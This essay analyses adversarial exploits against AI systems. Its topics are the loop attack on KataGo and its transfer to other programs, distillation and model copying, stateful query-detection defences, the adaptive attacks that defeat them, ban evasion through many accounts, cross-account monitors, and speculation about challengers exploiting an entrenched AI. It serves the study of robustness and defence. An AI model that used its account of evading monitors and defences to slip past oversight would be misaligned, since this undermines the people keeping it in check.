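The best human players almost never beat these programs. Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo 80,000. At these settings, both programs won most of their games against KataGo at 128 visits, roughly the number at which KataGo overtakes the best professionals. The samples are small, so the true win rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 12% against Leela Zero and from about 1% to 8% against ELF OpenGo.

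The adversary's search also hurt it in these games because the search still used KataGo's network to predict the opponent's replies. The adversary kept preparing for moves that Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo did not play. These bad predictions probably caused some of the drop in win rate, but Wang and colleagues report no games in which the adversary queried its new opponents instead, so the size of the effect is unknown.

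An attacker with a 5% win rate would probably fail in a single attempt, but repeated attempts make at least one win much more likely. At the measured rates, the adversary would have about an even chance of winning at least once in 11 games against Leela Zero, or in 20 against ELF OpenGo.

### A human learns the trick

Pelrine, the team's Go expert, used the exploit against other programs much more successfully than the adversary did. He studied records of the adversary's games and then played without computer help.

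Pelrine's main opponent was JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo unconnected with the research team. It was then the strongest bot available on KGS, a public Go server. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against it. In the game he lost, he captured the loop as planned, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He then let the bot start with three, five and finally nine extra stones on the board, and won each time. With nine extra stones, a human professional would beat practically any opponent.

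*Human games* adds that he won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. He also beat both Leela Zero and a newer KataGo network at 100,000 visits.

| Attacker | Target | Target's search per move | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic adversary | KataGo | 4,096 visits | 97.3% of 1,000 |
| Cyclic adversary | Leela Zero | Up to 40,000 visits | 8 of 132 |
| Cyclic adversary | ELF OpenGo | 80,000 visits | 5 of 142 |
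| Pelrine | Leela Zero | 4,096 visits | 6 of 9 |
| Pelrine | JBXKata005 | Normal server conditions | 14 of 15 |

Pelrine broadly follows the adversary's method, but he also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. By move 36 of a game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, he had placed the small group he wanted KataGo to surround. By move 95 he had arranged the board so that filling the last gap in the ring was KataGo's best move. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210.

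The plan leaves room for mistakes. In the game with nine extra stones, Pelrine's encirclement had many holes, and the bot could easily have saved its group or captured some of his key stones, but it did neither.

Pelrine won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero and the adversary won 8 of 132, a gap too large to be luck. Nine games are too few to measure his win rate precisely, though, and Leela Zero searched less deeply against him than against the adversary. Pelrine probably did better because he understood the purpose of the plan and could adjust it to his opponent's play, while the adversary's moves depended on predictions that fitted KataGo. Most of the adversary's million or so practice games went into finding the plan, which a strong player could then learn from a set of game records.

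Other players then used the idea to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. FineArt belongs to the Chinese company Tencent, and the public can't download and run it as they can KataGo. Wang and colleagues mention these wins but don't say how many games they took, so the success rate against FineArt is unknown.

### Why it carried over

These Go programs all learned through self-play combined with search, so their training data probably had similar gaps, such as a lack of giant loops. They also used similar convolutional networks, so the wins against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo cannot show by themselves whether the shared training or the shared architecture made them possible. The transformer's vulnerability to loops suggests that training matters more.

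Transfer has been measured better in image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a program misjudges it, such as a picture that still looks like a dog to people but that the program labels as a truck. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) trained two classifiers of different designs on the same small pictures. They made adversarial examples using the first classifier and showed them to the second, which the attack had never queried.

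Between 59% and 74% of the examples also fooled the second classifier, depending on how the researchers made them. When the attack had to produce one particular wrong label, only 19% did. These figures are probably close to the best case for an attacker, since both classifiers learned from the same pictures with the same training settings.

A defender can make transfer harder by training the target on adversarial examples made from several other systems. With this training, attacks that aimed for any wrong label succeeded 14% to 16% of the time, about as often as the classifier misjudged unaltered pictures. The attack that aimed for a specific wrong label succeeded 1% of the time. But the training also nearly doubled the classifier's error rate on unaltered pictures, from 7.8% to 14.6%.

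### How similar is similar enough?

Even two versions of KataGo can have different weaknesses. Wang and colleagues trained one adversary against KataGo's strongest network and another against a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. At every level of search they tried, each adversary did better against the network it had trained against. The adversary trained against the stronger network did worse against the weaker one, so general strength did not decide the result.

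Attacks also transferred better between versions that were closer together in training. In the main training run, the attack that worked on the strongest network also worked well on the network from a quarter of the way through, but not on a much earlier one. An attack on that early network did not work well on the later two.

Further training against a stand-in can make an exploit work less well against the real target. For much of its training, the pass adversary won more than 90% of its games against both the strongest network and the earlier one. As it kept training against the strongest, its win rate against the earlier network fell to about 22%. The researchers saw this drop because they had both networks. An attacker with only the stand-in would see a win rate near 100% and no sign that the exploit was becoming less effective against the real target.

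This may also help explain Pelrine's success, because the plan he took from the records was general and lacked the fine detail that the adversary had fitted to KataGo.

### Building a copy of the target

If no similar system exists, an attacker can try to build one by collecting examples of how the target responds in different situations and training a network to respond the same way. The attacker can then practise against this copy in private, as often as needed.

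The simplest source of examples is a record of the target's ordinary play, but that play rarely reaches the positions that matter. Suppose a dangerous loop came up once in 10,000 of a Go program's normal games. A record of a million of its moves would cover fewer than 7,000 games and have a roughly even chance of containing no such loop. A copy trained on that record might match the target almost perfectly in normal positions and still handle loops differently. The transformer's loop problem suggests that, for Go, training a fresh program by the target's own method would probably reproduce the weakness more reliably than copying its moves.

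An attacker who can choose the queries can get examples of rarer situations, but needs a great many queries to do so. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) reviews attacks that copy image classifiers. Attacks that start without any suitable pictures need, on average, more than 100 queries per example in the target's training set. Copying a classifier trained on 50,000 pictures would therefore take more than five million queries. The paper also cites a survey of deployed systems, most of which outsiders could not query at all. Others allowed as few as 100 or 1,000 queries.

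Fewer queries give weaker copies. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, the attacker used 8,192 queries to train a copy that only had to match the target classifier near a single picture. Adversarial examples made on the copy fooled the target 14% of the time. The method didn't work when the attacker wanted a specific wrong label.

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) distinguishes two limits on an attacker. The query budget is the number of questions the attacker can put to the target, which depends on money, the provider's quotas and monitoring, and the attacker's ability to get around them. The data budget is the supply of questions worth asking, which are expensive to write in large numbers. This second limit is harder to overcome when looking for an unknown blind spot, because the attacker doesn't know in advance which questions would reveal it.

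Copying has nevertheless happened on a very large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of training their own models on answers from its language model, Claude. This technique, called distillation, is common and legitimate when a company uses it on its own models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. These are Anthropic's own figures, and it has a commercial and political interest in the matter, since it supports restricting exports of advanced chips to China.

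The copiers reportedly wanted Claude's skills in areas such as coding and using software tools, and Anthropic's account does not cover whether the copies also shared Claude's weaknesses. A copy can be useful to a competitor without being a good stand-in to practise exploits on. It also goes out of date. According to Anthropic, when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

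### A target that remembers the questions

Querying the real target leaves evidence of an attack. Most query-based attacks on image classifiers start with one picture, change it slightly, see how the answer changes, and repeat this thousands of times. Each query can look harmless, but ordinary users rarely send a long series of nearly identical pictures.

A stateful defence looks for such series. Chen and colleagues built the first one against this kind of attack, for a service whose users need an account. It works as follows:

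1. For each new picture, a separate network computes a list of 256 numbers, with similar lists for pictures that look alike to a person.
2. The service compares that list with the ones it has stored from the same account's recent queries and finds the 50 closest.
3. If the average distance to those 50 is below a fixed threshold, the service treats the query as part of an attack.
4. It then clears the account's history and closes the account, either at once or after a random delay so that the attacker cannot tell which query gave the attack away.

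Storing short lists instead of whole pictures keeps the cost down. The researchers estimated that storage would cost at most $0.14 a month, even for a user who sent the maximum number of queries all day.

They measured the defence by the number of alarms an attacker set off before producing one successful adversarial example, since the attacker would lose an account with each alarm. One standard attack needed 14,720 queries on average and set off 288 alarms. Another needed 325,200 and set off 6,377. Both set off about one alarm every 51 queries, the fastest rate possible for a system that needs 50 earlier pictures for comparison. The team then designed attacks specifically to get past the defence, and the most effective of these still set off 97 alarms per success.

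The team also estimated the cost of producing one adversarial example without setting off an alarm. At a commercial image service's 2019 prices, the best attack would have cost about $20 in queries with no defence in place. Against a service that stored each account's last 10,000 queries, it would have cost about $1,500. If the service stored every query for 100 hours, the attack would have taken more than a year.

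The defence has two gaps that matter for exploits in general. First, it cannot detect practice on a different system, because the target receives no queries until the attack itself. Leela Zero's only contact with the cyclic adversary, for example, was the games they played. Second, the defence only makes it harder to cause an error on a picture the attacker has chosen, which does not stop an attacker who would be satisfied with any error. The protected classifier was right 92% of the time, so someone sending unrelated pictures could expect a mistake after about 13 of them.

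### Honest users who look like attackers

Chen and colleagues set their threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures sent in random order. A service answering a million such queries a day would raise about a thousand false alarms, and the researchers acknowledge that a real service might need a lower false-alarm rate.

Some honest users also send similar queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives the example of still images from a security camera, which show the same scene again and again. The same happens in Go, where a player reviewing a game with KataGo queries one position after another, each differing from the last by a single stone. The adversary's search also queried long series of closely related positions.

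A defender can reduce false alarms by flagging only the closest matches, but will then miss more attacks. The table shows the effect with invented numbers. Suppose each query gets a distance score, which is lower the more the query resembles earlier ones. Honest users' scores average 10 and attackers' scores average 5, both with a standard deviation of 2.

| The service flags scores below | Attack queries flagged | Honest queries flagged |
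|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 50% | 0.6% |
| 7 | 84% | 6.7% |

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) proves that this kind of trade-off applies to a broad class of similarity measures. The false-alarm rate a defence accepts limits the share of attack queries it can detect. In the paper's tests of two existing defences on collections of a million pictures, every improvement in detection came with more false alarms.

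A defender can tolerate a low detection rate per query because attackers make so many queries. At the strictest threshold in the table, an attacker who sends ten related queries has about a 96% chance of setting off at least one alarm, assuming each query is detected independently. An honest user who sends ten queries has a 1% chance. The difficult cases are attackers who need few queries and honest users who send many similar ones.

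### From near 0% to near 100%

Later stateful defences seemed to stop query-based attacks completely. The best known, Blacklight (2022), keeps one memory for all accounts, so opening new accounts does not help the attacker. It refuses suspicious queries instead of closing accounts. In its developers' tests, it cut the success rate of the leading attacks to 0%.

Those results did not hold against attackers who adapted to the defences. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) tested four stateful defences, including Blacklight and the one by Chen and colleagues, and left each running normally throughout. Existing attacks had succeeded almost 0% of the time against the best of these defences. The adapted attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time against all four, on several datasets and with a realistic number of queries. When the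 team changed the defences in response, the attacks still worked most of the time.

In *The Adaptive Arms Race*, Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues (2023) then trained attacks and defences against each other. One of the resulting defences withstood Feng and colleagues' attack completely. But their trained attacks also got past Blacklight, and they conclude that defences which control how a system responds are necessary but not sufficient, because an attacker who adapts will eventually defeat any defence that stays the same.

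A success rate of 0% or 100% in these studies therefore reflects which side adapted last as much as the defence itself. Chen and colleagues tested attacks designed to beat their own system, which was good practice, but other researchers found stronger attacks four years later. The results can also make a defence look too weak, since one that failed against Feng and colleagues' attackers may still stop people with less skill or time.

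Tsingenopoulos and colleagues point out that the classifiers behind these defences cannot update their own judgements during an attack, so only the guard around them can react. If an attacker gets past the guard, the classifier's weakness is still there. The learners in the previous section, by contrast, shifted their choices after every round.

### What query limits and bans do to the cost

Feng and colleagues regard Chen and colleagues' defence as trivial to break, because an attacker can open many accounts cheaply. In 2019, needing 97 accounts to produce one altered picture looked like a serious obstacle. Anthropic describes a single network of resellers that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, enough for about 200 such pictures. Bans did not shut that network down, and the company writes that "when one account is banned, a new one takes its place."

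The exchanges Anthropic counted average about 670 per account, so each account may not have looked unusual. Anthropic says it found the campaigns by looking for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, identical timing, and tens of thousands of similar requests for the same narrow skill. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, but by then the campaign had already collected a great deal of data.

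An attacker can get around a per-user speed limit by opening more accounts, but the total price stays the same. The earlier estimate for the cyclic adversary was about 33 billion queries to KataGo's network. Chen and colleagues quote the image service's 2019 terms as 1,800 queries a minute per user and $1.50 per thousand queries. If KataGo had been available only on those terms, the queries would have taken about 35 years with one account or about 13 hours with 24,000 accounts, and would have cost about $50 million either way. A fixed allowance of 1,000 queries per account would have been a much stronger barrier, since the attacker would have needed 33 million accounts.

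The effect of a ban depends on how long it takes to replace an account. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes a way for an AI developer to measure this. One team of testers tries to get past the developer's other safeguards, and the developer tells them whenever it would have banned them. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks, and the developer adds that time to the length of the attack for each ban the first team would have received. If an attack gets 97 accounts banned, the bans add about four days when a new account takes an hour and more than three months when it takes a day. The paper does not report results from a real service.

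Stronger identity checks are the obvious way to make accounts slower to replace. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) suggests that AI providers could adopt the customer verification rules that banks already follow. The defence it proposes assumes that the provider can link a user's activity over time to one stable identity. Anthropic says it has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people had most often used to set up fraudulent accounts.

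A monitor can instead look for connections between accounts, whoever owns them. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested this on attackers who divide a cyberattack among many accounts so that no single conversation looks harmful. An ordinary monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught these attackers only a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack. The team's monitor scores each request for suspicion and groups it with similar requests from all users. When a group's combined suspicion score is high enough, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

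This monitor caught the divided attacks about 30% earlier than ordinary monitors did, and it caused almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. The team then had testers who knew exactly how it worked attack it for two months, and used the results to strengthen it. The monitor also caught some ordinary attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, because attackers reused similar wording on different accounts.

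These are simulated results. Honest conversations outnumbered harmful ones by 10 or 100 to one in the main tests, and a real service would have a far higher ratio. The monitor's advantage shrank as honest traffic increased, though it did not disappear. The monitor also relies on each request looking at least slightly suspicious. Requests in a cyberattack often do, but questions about odd Go positions do not, and someone searching for a blind spot may send nothing else.

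## Do narrow rules favour the attacker or the defender?

The Go attackers had at most 362 legal moves on each turn, under rules that never changed. These limits give an attacker less to search through, but they also give a defender less to guard against, so it isn't obvious which side gains.

### What the attacker gains

The cyclic adversary's 600 visits per move would have been enough to try every legal move once and still follow up the promising ones. There are about 130,000 two-move continuations, but the adversary could skip most of them because it could use KataGo's network to see which replies were likely.

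The rules are also exact. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, set out the threat model that Wang and colleagues later adopted, and their description shows why this matters. Suppose the game is in state $s$, the attacker chooses action $a$ and the target chooses action $b$. The rules give the probability $T(s' \mid s,a,b)$ that the next state is $s'$. If the target follows a fixed strategy $\pi$, the attacker faces a game for one player, in which the next state has probability

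$$T_{\text{attacker}}(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_b \pi(b \mid s)\,T(s' \mid s,a,b)$$

In Go, each pair of moves leads to exactly one position, so anyone can calculate $T$. The only unknown is $\pi$, and gray-box access let the adversary look up an approximation to it. Outside a game, an attacker would usually have to learn both $T$ and $\pi$ from experience.

The attacker also gets a clear result from every game, and the target can do little about being attacked. KataGo cannot leave the board, change the rules or retaliate after the game. It can resign, but that gives the attacker the win.

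### Why Go should be easy to defend

Tseng and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same rules. They expected Go to be unusually favourable for building a robust program, partly because an adversary has few valid moves each turn. Go programs also play far better than any human. Since the game is zero-sum, a program shouldn't have to give up ordinary performance to become more robust, as image classifiers often do. The defenders also knew which attack to stop first, and people can easily teach a novice to avoid the loop.

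None of their defences withstood newly trained adversaries. They take this as evidence that robustness in other domains will need a concerted effort, and that superhuman average performance plus a few simple defences won't be enough.

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that a game with few legal moves leaves few things to defend. Go has around $10^{170}$ positions, and the target has to handle whichever ones the attacker can reach. There are far more possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, about $10^{7400}$, but a defender can't check either set one by one. KataGo's 56.6 million training games contained something like ten billion positions. A program's safety therefore depends on how well it applies what it learned from those positions to the rest. Having few legal moves did not stop KataGo from often failing at this when only the shape of the loop changed.

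### The loop needs room

Smaller boards have fewer legal moves, so comparing results across board sizes is a rough test of whether narrow rules favour the attacker or the defender. Wang and colleagues ran the cyclic adversary against KataGo, at 8,192 visits, on boards from 7 by 7 to 19 by 19, and it failed to win on boards below 12 by 12. The table shows some of the sizes, with the share of the adversary's training games played on each.

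| Board | Most legal moves | Share of training games | Did the cyclic adversary win any games? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 by 9 | 82 | 4% | No |
| 11 by 11 | 122 | 3% | No |
| 12 by 12 | 145 | 4% | Yes |
| 13 by 13 | 170 | 10% | Yes |
| 19 by 19 | 362 | 35% | Yes |

The cyclic attack needs space for the loop and for the adversary's stones on both sides of it. The pass adversary needed much less space, and it won on every board size when KataGo played without search.

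Lack of practice doesn't seem to explain the failures. Only 11% of the training games took place on boards of 11 by 11 or smaller, but the adversary played about 40,000 games on the 9-by-9 board, as many as on the 12-by-12. The comparison is imperfect because practice on the 13-by-13 board probably helped more on the 12-by-12 board than on the 9-by-9, and a typing error in the settings swapped White's bonus points between the 8-by-8 and 9-by-9 boards during training.

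The curriculum also put little pressure on the adversary to find a weakness on small boards. The adversary could have lost every game on boards up to 11 by 11 and still reached the 75% win rate it needed to advance. An adversary trained only on small boards might find a different trick, but Wang and colleagues do not report training one.

A small board probably doesn't remove the misjudgement. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained misjudged a loop on an 11-by-11 board. That was a different program, but the result suggests that a target can have the weakness on a board too small for an attacker to force a loop.

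### Robots that fall over

Gleave and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated robot games. Their targets had learned by self-play over 680 to 1,360 million time steps. Each adversary trained against a fixed target for 20 million steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores.

In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The adversary, playing as the blocker, lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up. The runner fell over without being touched, and the adversary won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

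The researchers then hid the blocker's position from the runner by always showing it a typical starting position. The blinded runner did worse against a normal blocker, losing 78% of games, but won 99% against the adversary. So the adversary had been winning because what the runner saw made it move badly.

The researchers therefore expected a target to be easier to exploit if the attacker controlled more of its input. They compared two versions of sumo wrestling, one with humanoid robots and the other with four-legged robots called ants. The humanoid target receives 24 numbers describing its opponent's joints, and the ant receives 15. The attacker won much less often in the ant version.

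This is only weak evidence that more room helps the attacker. The numbers describe what the target sees, not how many moves the attacker has. The test also used only two kinds of body, and four legs may simply make a robot harder to topple.

The humanoid games allow another comparison, with the same type of body. In sumo, a player who falls over loses, so the adversary could not lie on the ground and learned to kneel in the centre of the ring instead. One of the three targets fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games against the other two, less often than the best normal opponents did. The rule against falling excluded most of the adversary's strange positions and seems to have made the attack less reliable, although the games differ in other ways too.

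Retraining also gave mixed results here. When the researchers trained the runner against the adversary, the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to around 10%. They then trained a new adversary, which lay on the ground to trip the runner and won at least as often as the first had. The retrained KataGo networks mostly lost to new versions of the loop, so the simulated physics seems to have left room for an attack that differed more from the original.

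Retraining only against the adversary also made the runner lose its ability to play against a normal blocker. A runner retrained against both lost 57% of games to the normal blocker, up from 48%. A program can therefore lose ordinary strength during defensive training even though the rules of a zero-sum game like this one don't require it.

### Taking moves away from the target

The experiments so far varied how much freedom the attacker had. *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) instead studies restrictions on the target. The attacker controls the environment, as a platform's operator might, and does not play the game itself. Before the target chooses, the attacker can delete one of the target's legal moves, but it always leaves at least one.

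The main tests used Leduc poker, with larger decks to create more situations. The target first learned by self-play, then kept learning while the attacker adjusted its choice of removed actions every 500 games. The table compares this learned removal with removing actions at random. The first column gives the number of situations the target can face, given the cards and bets it has seen. The results are the target's average points per hand.

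| Situations | No removal | Random removal | Learned removal | Learned result ÷ random result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 | −0.10 | −1.17 | −2.57 | 2.2 |
| 389 | −0.15 | −0.60 | −2.74 | 4.6 |
| 1,496 | −0.18 | −0.68 | −3.19 | 4.7 |
| 5,531 | −0.09 | −0.63 | −3.00 | 4.8 |

Kujur reads the last column as a sign that the attacker's advantage grows with the size of the game. But nearly all of the growth comes between the first two rows, mostly because random removal did less harm. The learned attack was only slightly more damaging in the larger games. If the loss is measured from the "no removal" column instead, the ratios are about 2.3, 5.8, 6.0 and 5.4, with no steady rise after 389 situations.

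Two games outside poker also don't fit a simple trend. Learned removal did 1.9 times as much damage as random removal in a small chase game with 149 situations, but only 1.4 times as much in a resource-collecting game with 18,604. Kujur suggests that many situations in the second game matter about equally, so the attacker has fewer critical ones to target. That seems a better explanation than size. The Leduc games all have the same three actions, so they show the effect of adding situations but give little evidence about adding actions.

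Kujur's threat model is very different from the one in the Go attacks. The Go adversary had to make legal moves against a frozen target, whereas Kujur's attacker could change which moves were legal and faced a target that kept learning throughout. Kujur's attacker could also see the target's private card. In a version of standard Leduc poker where the attacker saw only public information, it still did much more damage than removing legal moves at random.

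Continued learning did not protect the target. In another test on standard Leduc poker, removing actions from an already trained target, with no further learning, cut its result from +0.05 to −0.58. When training continued without those actions, the result fell to −2.65, probably because the opponent was also learning and got better at exploiting the gaps. The limit on a no-regret learner's losses assumes that it has some strategy that counters the attack, and this attacker was removing such strategies.

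The patch against the pass attack accidentally had a similar effect, because it forced KataGo to play into standoffs. In one won position that Wang and colleagues describe, the original KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, while the patched version lost by 25.5.

Removing an opponent's options requires control over the surroundings, which an entrenched AI is much more likely to have than a challenger.

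### Options the other side did not foresee

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s, offers a third view, that open settings favour the more capable side. His view relies on the idea of a rich domain. *Rich domain* defines a domain as rich, relative to human intelligence, to the extent that it meets two conditions. Its strategies are too numerous and irregular for people to search through all the best ones, and its known workings don't let people easily prove that some event cannot happen or that some goal is out of reach.

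The page lists examples from poor to rich: tic-tac-toe, chess and Go as abstract games, then tic-tac-toe in the real world, the human brain, the internet and the real world as a whole. Real-world tic-tac-toe ranks as richer than Go, presumably because a real player can distract, bribe or threaten the opponent. Go has far too many strategies to search, but its rules still guarantee some things, such as that an opponent can never place two stones in one turn.

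Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent uncontainable in a domain if people can't hold all of its possible strategies in mind or predict sharply what it can and can't do. For a novice, a strong chess program is uncontainable on the board but easily containable in the wider world, because the novice knows it won't knock the board over.

On this view, a game's rules protect the weaker side by limiting what the stronger one can do, and an entrenched AI would have no such limits. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* includes the ability to devise real-world strategies that people did not foresee in its list of properties that could make an AI powerful enough to matter on a large scale.

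The same literature leaves open the possibility that a weaker challenger could succeed. *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that an AI could be unpredictable even if it were less competent than humans overall, provided it searched a part of a rich domain that humans find hard to handle. The cyclic adversary did something like this to KataGo, although it needed about a million games to find its strategy.

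Lisý and Bowling's poker tests give more direct evidence about extra options. Their attack lost to one bot when limited to the four actions the bot had planned for, but won heavily when it could use 56 bet sizes. The extra options helped even though the attack looked ahead less than a good player would and wasn't the more capable side. The poker bot Libratus could recalculate its play after an unexpected bet only because the rules of poker specify every possible bet. In the real world, a target has no complete list of what an opponent might do.

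*The Power of Intelligence*, a forum essay, objects that intelligence can only achieve so much in some domains, such as predicting the behaviour of a human brain, so even unlimited cognitive ability would not give unlimited skill in the world. If so, a more capable side may think of many more plans without being able to tell which will work. Yudkowsky's argument still seems right about which side has the advantage, but none of these sources measures how large it is.

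### How many weaknesses, and how cheap to find

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the number of weaknesses with the effort needed to find one. An open setting probably has more weaknesses, because more can go wrong. But an attacker needs only one, and how hard it is to find depends on how often a plan works and how long each test takes.

The table illustrates this with invented numbers, for an attacker who tries plans at random until one works.

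| | Board game | Open setting |
|---|---|---|
| Possible plans | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Plans that work | 10 | 100,000 |
| Chance that a random plan works | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Time to test one plan | 1 minute | 1 month |
| Tests at the same time | 1,000 | 1 |
| Average time to find a plan that works | 100 minutes | About 830 years |

The open setting has 10,000 times as many weaknesses, and a random plan is ten times as likely to work there. The attacker still does far worse because each test is slow and there is only one real target.

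Real attackers learn from their trials instead of choosing at random. The Go adversary learned something from every game, including the ones it lost, and Kujur's attacker needed only 10,000 to 12,500 games to learn which removals did the most harm. But this learning also depends on tests being easy to run. An attacker who cannot run many tests has to rely on understanding the target well enough to guess which plans will work, and greater capability would help most with this.

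Tseng and colleagues use three measures of robustness that reflect part of this distinction. The first is whether an attacker can make a program commit game-losing blunders that a human would avoid. The second is how much compute it takes to train an adversary that beats the program, and it is the only one that measures how hard an exploit is to find. The third, which they call more speculative, is whether the program can overcome its weaknesses by searching longer.

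The warning about other domains is most convincing for the first measure. If a superhuman program still makes basic blunders in a game with few moves and fixed rules, there is little reason to expect fewer blunders where the rules are looser. But those blunders may be harder for an attacker to find, because the features that should have made Go easy to defend also let the attackers run unlimited tests quickly and get exact results.

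Defenders can use the same tests. Self-play had probably removed KataGo's easy weaknesses, which would explain why attackers needed a trained adversary to find the loop attack. The attackers' advantage came from continuing to search after KataGo's training stopped.

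## Would an entrenched AI stay fixed long enough to be exploited?

Unlike a released KataGo network, an entrenched AI might never finish training. A challenger would have a frozen target only if the AI went long enough without modifying itself, or if the part with the weakness did not change.

### Weights, behaviour and the set of systems

An AI can change in three ways:

1. Its weights can change through training. Wu changed KataGo's weights when he trained it on loop positions.
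2. Its behaviour can change while the weights stay the same, if someone alters its memory, its instructions or the filters around it. The rule that stopped KataGo from passing early was a change of this sort.
3. The set of systems it relies on can change. The operator of a Go server could use Leela Zero instead of KataGo for some games, or have one program check the other's moves.

The pass attack stopped working as soon as the researchers added their rule. The loop attack still worked under that rule, and a human could use it against other programs, so it would have kept working after some changes of all three kinds.

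### Deployed systems in 2026

Companies mostly keep a language model's weights fixed between releases. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a developer usually trains a model, freezes it, evaluates it and then deploys it. The model learns nothing from its users until the developer trains a new version. The paper adds that developers disclose little about how often they train new versions. An attacker would therefore have a frozen target until the next release, but might not know when that release had happened.

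Changing a model's weights during use is expensive and complicated, as *Memento-Skills* (2026) notes. The usual result, according to the forum post *When Memories Get Good*, is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the network already knew. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) adds the problem of "loss of certification". Benchmark reports, security reviews and integration tests all apply to one particular set of weights, so they go out of date when the weights change. An entrenched AI would not need anyone's approval, but it would presumably run its own tests, which would go out of date in the same way.

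Some developers are working around these problems. Inc. Russia reported in November 2026 that the start-up Trajectory automatically retrains its customers' open models on feedback from their work, under human supervision. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a "sleep" phase, proposed by Google researchers, in which a model goes offline and moves what it has recently learned into its long-term weights. It stores new facts in fresh parameters instead of overwriting old ones. Google had not announced a product that uses this method.

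An AI's behaviour changes much more easily than its weights. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), The Memory Company gave two models an external memory and left their weights frozen. After each task, the system turned the outcome or a user's correction into a short written rule that the model could look up later. Success rates rose over repeated trials as the rules accumulated, but stayed flat without the memory. A challenger that had practised against such a system last month would face the same network but different behaviour.

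A single released model usually serves many users and products, so one weakness can appear in all of them. But operators can replace the model. The Memory Company also tested whether each of its two models could use the rules the other had collected. If that works well in general, an operator could switch models and keep most of what the old one had learned.

### Could it find its own weaknesses?

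The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) argues in *AGI-08 Talk* that markets and natural selection create pressure to fix only the mistakes that some rival is already exploiting. He thinks an AI that examined its own design would consider every possible vulnerability and remove those it had the resources to remove. His main example of a vulnerability is a circular preference. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis would pay for each move and end up back in Memphis with less money.

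KataGo's loop error is a misjudgement of the position, which a system can make even if its preferences are perfectly consistent. Checking an AI's preferences would not reveal such an error, so the AI would have to search for it much as the Go researchers did.

An entrenched AI would be well placed to find its own weaknesses, because it could attack a copy of itself with all the advantages the Go attackers had and could also read its own weights. In Go, though, a newly trained adversary could still beat the network after nine rounds of this sort of search.

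A possible shortcut is to have one model look for flaws in another's weights. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, researchers at MIT reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had worked out from a network's weights alone that it played the video game Pong. Astra also repaired a small language model by changing 0.016% of its weights, which raised its score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1%. But the bug was already known, and the repaired models were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who was not involved, thinks Astra could probably do this only because it had trained on earlier experiments by people.

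A model that edits its own weights has a harder task. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights could change some of them and test the results. In the main series of eight sessions, it submitted three edits and withdrew the other five attempts. The best edit raised its accuracy on new maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Three smaller versions either made no edit or broke themselves. Nobody had replicated the result by late November, and higher average accuracy on maths problems doesn't show that a model can resist an opponent looking for the worst case.

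A more informative experiment would have a model and an outside attacker, with equal compute, each search for an unknown blind spot in a network the size of the model. If the model regularly found the blind spot first, a challenger would have little hope of finding one that the entrenched AI had missed.

### Repairing the weakness after an attack

The AI could also wait for an attack and then fix the weaknesses it exposed. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit whose staff worked on the KataGo attack, suggests in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that in open-ended settings it may be enough for a system to detect exploitation and learn to defend against it while in use. FAR.AI considers this easier than making the system impossible to exploit, and notes that researchers have hardly studied it.

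To fix a weakness that a challenger exploits, an entrenched AI would have to notice the attack and survive it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning often collapsed only one move before its stones were captured, but its developers could train it on the lost games afterwards. An entrenched AI that discovered its mistake equally late might have lost something it could not recover.

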